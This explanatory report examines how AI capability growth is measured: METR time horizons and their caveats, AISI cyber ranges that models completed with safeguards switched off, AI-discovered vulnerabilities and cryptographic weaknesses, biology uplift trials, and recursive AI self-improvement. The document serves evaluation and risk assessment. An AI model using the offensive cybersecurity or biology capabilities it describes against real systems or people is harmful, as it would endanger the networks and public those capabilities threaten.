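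Reliability improves slowly as tasks get shorter, so the model in the example would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It does publish 80% horizons, which in the 2025 study were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. They doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons.

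*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account of the same data, in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% one, or 3.2 hours in the example. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider, which means models fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would predict from their results on long ones.

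The success rate that matters depends on the danger. Leaving an agent in charge of a server requires a very high one. An attacker who can retry, and can tell when an attempt has worked, might accept 10%, although the GPT-5 results suggest that retrying doesn't help on a sizable share of tasks.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts who cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is near, safety advocates who cite it as proof of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have reorganised their companies around it. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

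### The estimates from 2025 to mid-2026

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of seven months. The newest model, o3, was above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain, which suggested faster growth since 2024.

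METR revised the task set in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the changes: 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 updated, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours went from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, with results such as these (confidence intervals in brackets):

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
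| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The old models moved down and the new ones moved up, so the line got steeper. METR also fitted it from different starting years:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
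|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 197-day figure reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023 because METR couldn't easily rerun those models. The six doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, and the choice of starting year makes the biggest difference. Comparing the first row with the last is a fair way to argue that AI is accelerating, but the last row depends on about two years of models and has no published interval.

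In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model, was just under 12 hours.

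Two months later, on 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task set. No task was longer than about 30 hours, and only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Suppose that one model has a true horizon of 24 hours and another has 48, both with a slope of 0.6. The curve predicts 72% success for the first and 83% for the second on eight-hour tasks, and 45% and 60% on 30-hour tasks. Across the 31 tasks, the second model would therefore be expected to succeed on only three to five more than the first, and a slightly different choice of tasks could easily change the count by that much.

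The problem affected a risk assessment the following month. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR still judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of information Anthropic shared. It also noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion relied on judgement and on the developer's information, because the tests alone could not rule out much higher ability.

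Lee (2026), an outside observer, warned in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member wrote that in February 2026, agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons implied. The essay concludes that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar tasks long enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

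### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research and found that those skills were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. They used a second measure of capability, the MCI, alongside the time horizon, and ran robustness checks.

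Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and describes two kinds of new task. The first kind would take people far longer than anything in the original set. These tasks raise the limit on the task lengths METR can measure, which it reached in May, and continued growth on a set that includes them makes it less likely that the trend was a quirk of the old tasks. The second kind is more open-ended and needs judgement.

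The open-ended tasks address a bias in the original method. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, so a chart built only from such tasks will tend to reflect the AI abilities that are improving fastest. Developers have much less to train on when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results are a little hard to reconcile, but they may fit together if the newest designs are close to the standard METR's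 staff would accept and none is comfortably past it. This reading is tentative because it rests on two short verdicts.

Models are improving on these tasks, but nobody can yet say how fast, because a verdict of "borderline" has no unit and can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models do worse on them.

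Models' weakness at designing evaluations could support the claim that safeguards lag behind capabilities. If AI speeds up the engineering that produces new models more than it speeds up the design of tests for them, evaluators will fall further behind as models improve. However, the evidence for this weakness comes from a small number of tasks, and the gap may close within a generation or two of models.

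### Few long tasks and uncertain times

Most objections to the time horizon concern either the quality of the measurement or its relevance to real work. The most obvious measurement problem is the shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the early version, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers were already targeting in training. The essay argues that the chart therefore measures what companies are working on hardest and may not generalise, though it doesn't claim that they were trying to improve their position on the chart.

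METR concedes much of this. Version 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which narrowed the intervals, but METR calls them "still very wide". The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other 26. This weakens the method's main advantage over the ECI at the task lengths the newest models have reached.

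Human times vary a lot even where METR has them. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. These errors probably make recent models' horizons too high, because tasks whose recorded times are too long are overrepresented among the longest tasks. One rough correction reduces the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, while capping every task at eight hours reduces recent models' estimates by 10% to 15%.

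The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most other models it moved by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a few machine-learning research problems. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at that type of problem. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

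The doubling time is still much more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that every model takes the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all of their horizons together. That moves the trend line up without making it steeper. An error that affects only the newest models tilts the line, but only slightly. The horizon doubled about 7.7 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the second figure should be 35% lower, the increase shrinks by about 0.6 doublings, and growth over the period was about 8% slower than it looked.

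An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, because the data aren't public. If METR did, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than the chart shows.

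The new tasks added in version 1.1 are a partial counterexample, since they shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and admits that it had no strict rule for selecting them. Any single doubling time is therefore probably uncertain by about a fifth.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its performance improves. METR refitted Opus 4.6 on altered data in which the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail an easy task. Because Opus 4.6 did fail a few, the original fit had to be flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing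 those failures allowed a steeper curve.

METR tried about ten alternatives to its original curve, including some that allow for occasional blunders. Reasonable choices lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, and the results mostly stayed inside the published intervals. A version of the original curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on held-out tasks. METR regards the mix of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

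Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their approach also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

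Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal improvements, much as Lewis argued about capability measures in general. Some of the growth between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, took little improvement in ability. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth after that. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon roughly 12 times as long, which is a doubling about every three months, or about every four using the lower, private-task figure for Opus 4.6. All of that growth was in the range where the relationship is close to linear again. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

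### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR itself calls its tasks "much 'cleaner'" than real economically valuable labour. People disagree about how much this matters.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or took place in an environment that changed while the model worked. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after the researchers controlled for length, but performance improved at a similar pace on the messier half of the tasks and the cleaner half. This is METR's main reply to the objection, and it's a decent defense of the measured rate of progress. It gives weaker support to claims about the level of capability, and even the messier half consisted of tasks that a computer could score. METR later found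 that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A ten-hour horizon in programming is therefore poor evidence about the horizon in fields such as legal work or laboratory science. The measured growth rate can differ too. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easier problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

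*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest recent criticism, using internal company data. It compares horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from the ECI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply central estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

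Some of this gap probably comes from comparing different things. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, since METR had already said it couldn't measure horizons that long. If the companies' times come from staff who know the code, the contractor effect alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Real requests also include some that no model could fulfil, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of requests were like this, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon of the model in the earlier example would then fall from 2 hours to 24 minutes, even though the model was no less able.

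Naam is still right on the practical point that a manager who expects to hand over a day's work because the chart shows a horizon of a day will usually be disappointed. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam's argument about slow growth is weaker, because it depends on a few months of data from one company, and METR's own record shows how much a doubling time can change with the choice of tasks and starting date.

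## Trends in cybersecurity and biology

General indices track the pace of progress, but developers base release decisions mostly on what a model can do in a few dangerous fields. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its cybersecurity skills, but judged its profile in chemical and biological weapons "effectively similar" to that of earlier models for the overall risk assessment. A single index value could not have supported both conclusions. OpenAI also singled out cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold in that field.

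A mathematics benchmark only has to rank models. A test in a dangerous field has to stand in for a step in causing harm, so its designers need to know what steps an attack involves and which of them already stop people. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If someone has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out, their overall chance of success is 1%. A model that makes the planning perfect raises that to only 2%. A model that instead increases the chance of carrying out the plan to 20% raises the overall chance to 10%, but a written test of planning would show no improvement.

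Testers in these fields also focus more on the most a model can do than on its usual behaviour. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic included a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards and reported the highest score from several stages of training. Such scores overstate what an ordinary user could get from the finished product. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full abilities.

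### From single exercises to simulated attacks

The simplest cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a deliberately weakened program to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 exercises from the Cybench benchmark, and the model succeeded every time. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

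Harder tests use real software. CyberGym gives a model a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and asks it to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reproducing a flaw does not show that a model can exploit it, so Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. It still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, so success does not show that a model could break into an ordinary user's computer.

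The longest tests take place in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, has built several. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, includes results for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested. These are AISI's results for that model and later ones:

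| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders did not plant a way in. The models had to find their own, which is much closer to a real attack than solving a puzzle with a known answer.

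AISI ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds the caveats that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. An attacker who got the same performance could therefore try many networks cheaply, even if most of them were better defended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had advised AISI on the harder ranges, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

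Long chains of steps exaggerate differences between models, so the change from no successes to only successes between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months apart, may overstate the gain in capability. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of its runs. The newer Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10 would require 98.4% reliability per step, and GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 would require 96.3%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry them. Still, a fairly small gain in reliability per step can turn a range that no model finishes into one that a model usually finishes.

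Tests with several levels of difficulty give a better idea of the size of the improvement. The security company Irregular compared the same two OpenAI models on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
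| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement in a short time, but the best model still scores well below the maximum. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI, and counting the levels a model has passed would be a bad way to measure its progress.

### Doubling times in cybersecurity

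AISI measures growth with a cybersecurity version of the time horizon, set at a success rate of 80%. The tasks are short and self-contained, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

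In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. Its latest estimate, from February 2026, was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. When AISI published these results in May, it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

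The change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 probably overstates the acceleration. If both estimates covered the time since late 2024, the horizon would have doubled about 1.5 times in the first year and 1.7 times in the next three months. The two estimates more likely used somewhat different models or starting dates. The February figure is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But that check would not reveal errors in the tasks, which affect every model.

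A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method and ten professional security experts. It found that the time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year at AISI's rate and 4.3-fold at Lyptus's. This gap is not surprising, because such studies have few long tasks. At either rate, a year-old test result is badly out of date for planning safeguards.

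AISI is also running out of tasks long enough to measure further progress. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so the results give little indication of how much longer a task it could handle. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. In the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that more tokens would improve results further.

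In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disputes that there has been a break in the trend. It cites an early-2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models reached around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which the Forum regards as only slightly above the forecast. The Forum also considers models' ability to find real flaws to be on trend.

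The benchmark comparison is weaker than it looks, because the forecast implied a failure rate of 13% and Mythos Preview's was 7%, roughly half that. Repairing software is also a different skill from attacking it. However, the Forum's broader point is reasonable, because AISI is unsure whether the trend has changed.

### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

Real-world evidence avoids the problem of artificial tasks. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations had disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders, had already been using it to find and fix flaws.

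The size and timing of this increase make it likely that AI caused much of it. But the number of disclosures in a month also depends on how many flaws remain, how hard people look for them and when they publish, not only on how capable the tools are. Glasswing gave organisations a new tool and a reason to search at the same time. If they also put more staff on the work, some of the increase would have happened with an older model. Companies also often wait for a fix before disclosing a flaw, so June's total could include discoveries from several earlier months.

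AI causes some of the increase in searching, because a cheap, capable model makes searches worthwhile that nobody would have paid for before, so it would be a mistake to subtract all of it as noise. But the number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of the model's skill, and an even worse measure of growth in that skill. A tool that quickly found every flaw it could find would produce a burst of disclosures and then a decline, even though its ability stayed the same.

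Better evidence would compare Glasswing partners with similar organisations that had no access, and count serious flaws found per hour of searching. Neither measure would show whether the public was in more danger, because disclosures mostly record what defenders found, and a fixed flaw is usually good news. The harm depends on whether attackers find flaws first or attack systems whose owners have not installed the fix, so measuring it would require data on actual attacks.

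### Discoveries in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The discovery was not part of any benchmark. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward the switch of their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

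In July, Anthropic had already published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), in which its researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but by December the discoveries concerned methods that people relied on.

The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of the algorithms. On 2 December, three US agencies had already acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their switch. These positions are compatible because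 large systems take a long time to change and secrets can stay valuable for years. In its notice, the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, went a little further, saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms either. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation was not fully independent. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had also received a briefing. He advised people to prepare as if anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography were affected, but gave no technical details.

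Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary on the July findings, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES result is harder to verify because it is a modest speed-up of an attack that remains impractical. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. The public has neither code nor a proof for the December findings.

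A discovery has advantages over a test score as a measure of capability. It has no maximum, and a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knew. Cryptographers routinely look for such weaknesses, so finding a new one in a widely used method is strong evidence of ability. Two companies did so separately within months of each other, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

But discoveries are hard to use as evidence of how fast capabilities are growing. A score is reported with a number of attempts, whereas the joint statement omits how many attempts failed, how much computing the models used and how much the researchers helped. Without the dates, outsiders also cannot place the findings on a timeline of models. The change from July's results to December's suggests fast progress, but the companies chose what to look for and when to publish, and nobody has a scale for measuring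 the difference between the two sets of results.

### Biology on paper

Models had overtaken experts on written biology tests by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on virology questions that include images, and it scored 57%, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6 and an average of 22% for human experts. Further gains on such a test are hard to interpret because they only widen the lead that models already have over experts.

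Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to judge how much the model would help someone trying to cause a biological or chemical catastrophe. They used a scale from 0, for no help beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might provide. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved experts meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts praised its ability to combine published research from different fields, but found it overconfident and prone to overly complicated plans.

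In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by the 10 who used Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures.

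This trial also shows that trends are hard to read from small groups. In an earlier round, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology. The earlier group had four days to spend their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and with about ten people in a group, a few strong participants can change the average considerably.

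### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.) reports the most direct kind of test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work, a randomised controlled trial in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

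In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (about 4 of 77) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about 5 of 76) in the internet-only group. The difference was far from statistically significant ($P = 0.759$). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and the upper end would nearly double the completion rate. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 measures. This is only modest evidence that AI helped. Such a result would be very unlikely by chance if the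 measures were independent, but they came from the same people, and someone good at one laboratory task is probably good at others.

A study of computer-based work found a much clearer effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI significantly outperformed those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

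The difference between computer and laboratory tasks helps reconcile the two studies. On a computer, the model can do much of the work, and the participant mainly has to pass on its answer. In a laboratory, the participant has to carry out each step by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe it accurately enough for the model to help. A written troubleshooting question removes the need for the last two because it already includes the fact that there is a problem and the relevant details. Laboratory skills also take practice, which a good explanation can shorten but not replace.

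Novices also have trouble catching a model's mistakes. Anthropic's specialists found that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that this might partly be because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. If so, participants will tend to overestimate how much a model helped them, and evaluators can measure that help only from the results of the work.

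*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum essay, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner, so trials should study realistic attackers. This is a good reason not to treat the Active Site result as generally reassuring. A few trained people who save weeks of reading may be more dangerous than many beginners who get slightly further. But the evidence on experts is also thin, and in Anthropic's trials even biologists with PhDs produced no plan free of serious faults.

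### Measuring growth in each field

Of the two fields, only cybersecurity has a usable growth rate. AISI can fit a doubling time because it can give many models the same tasks within days. The rate applies to self-contained exercises, and AISI does not claim to know how it translates to defended networks. For simulated ranges, AISI's results give dates instead of a rate. A model first finished The Last Ones in April 2026, and models had solved a considerably harder range by December. A developer can use those eight months as a rough guide to how quickly safeguards may need replacing, but only if real defences improve no faster than the simulated ones.

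The danger also depends on how quickly less restricted models catch up. In July AISI found that open-weight models had reduced their lag in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Nobody can calculate a comparable doubling time for help with laboratory biology. Scores on written tests improve from model to model, but it is unclear how they relate to practical success. The one large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. If the frontier kept to its trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it had gained roughly 20 points by December 2026. Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. Each trial would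 also take months to run and analyse, and developers would probably release several new models in that time.

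## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anyone who plans with a past growth rate assumes that researchers will keep improving models at about the same speed. This assumption has become weaker because developers now use AI for much of the work of building new models. If AI makes this work faster, trends fitted to earlier years will underestimate later progress, and tests or safeguards scheduled from those trends will come too late. A one-off speed-up of 10% would hardly matter, but one that grows with each new model could make the old trends useless within a few years, so even a small measured effect deserves attention.

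The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that could design and develop its own successor without people, but adds that "we are not there yet". AI could also substantially accelerate research before automating it fully, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its February 2026 risk report.

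### The feedback loop and its possible limits

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model.

A rough formula shows when such a loop accelerates. Suppose that each generation of models multiplies the available research labour by $a$. Extra labour without extra computing power raises total effort by only $a^b$, where $b$ is between 0 and 1. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so each generation takes $d$ times as much effort as the one before. From one generation to the next, the speed of progress then changes by a factor of

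$$\frac{a^b}{d}$$

With the invented values $a = 3$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 1.5$, the factor is about 1.15, so progress gets 15% faster with each generation. If $d$ is 2 instead, the factor is 0.87 and progress slows down, even though AI still triples the labour each time. So fairly small changes in these values can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Weak research judgement would lower $a$, because a model that codes quickly but chooses poor experiments adds less useful labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. These scores may slightly overstate Claude's judgement, since people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points. The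 evaluations that models designed for METR are another sign that their judgement is still weak.

Limited computing power and slow experiments lower $b$. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so better algorithms could require ever larger training runs. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, since research has already sped up about twofold without hitting one, but he still considers a later bottleneck plausible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

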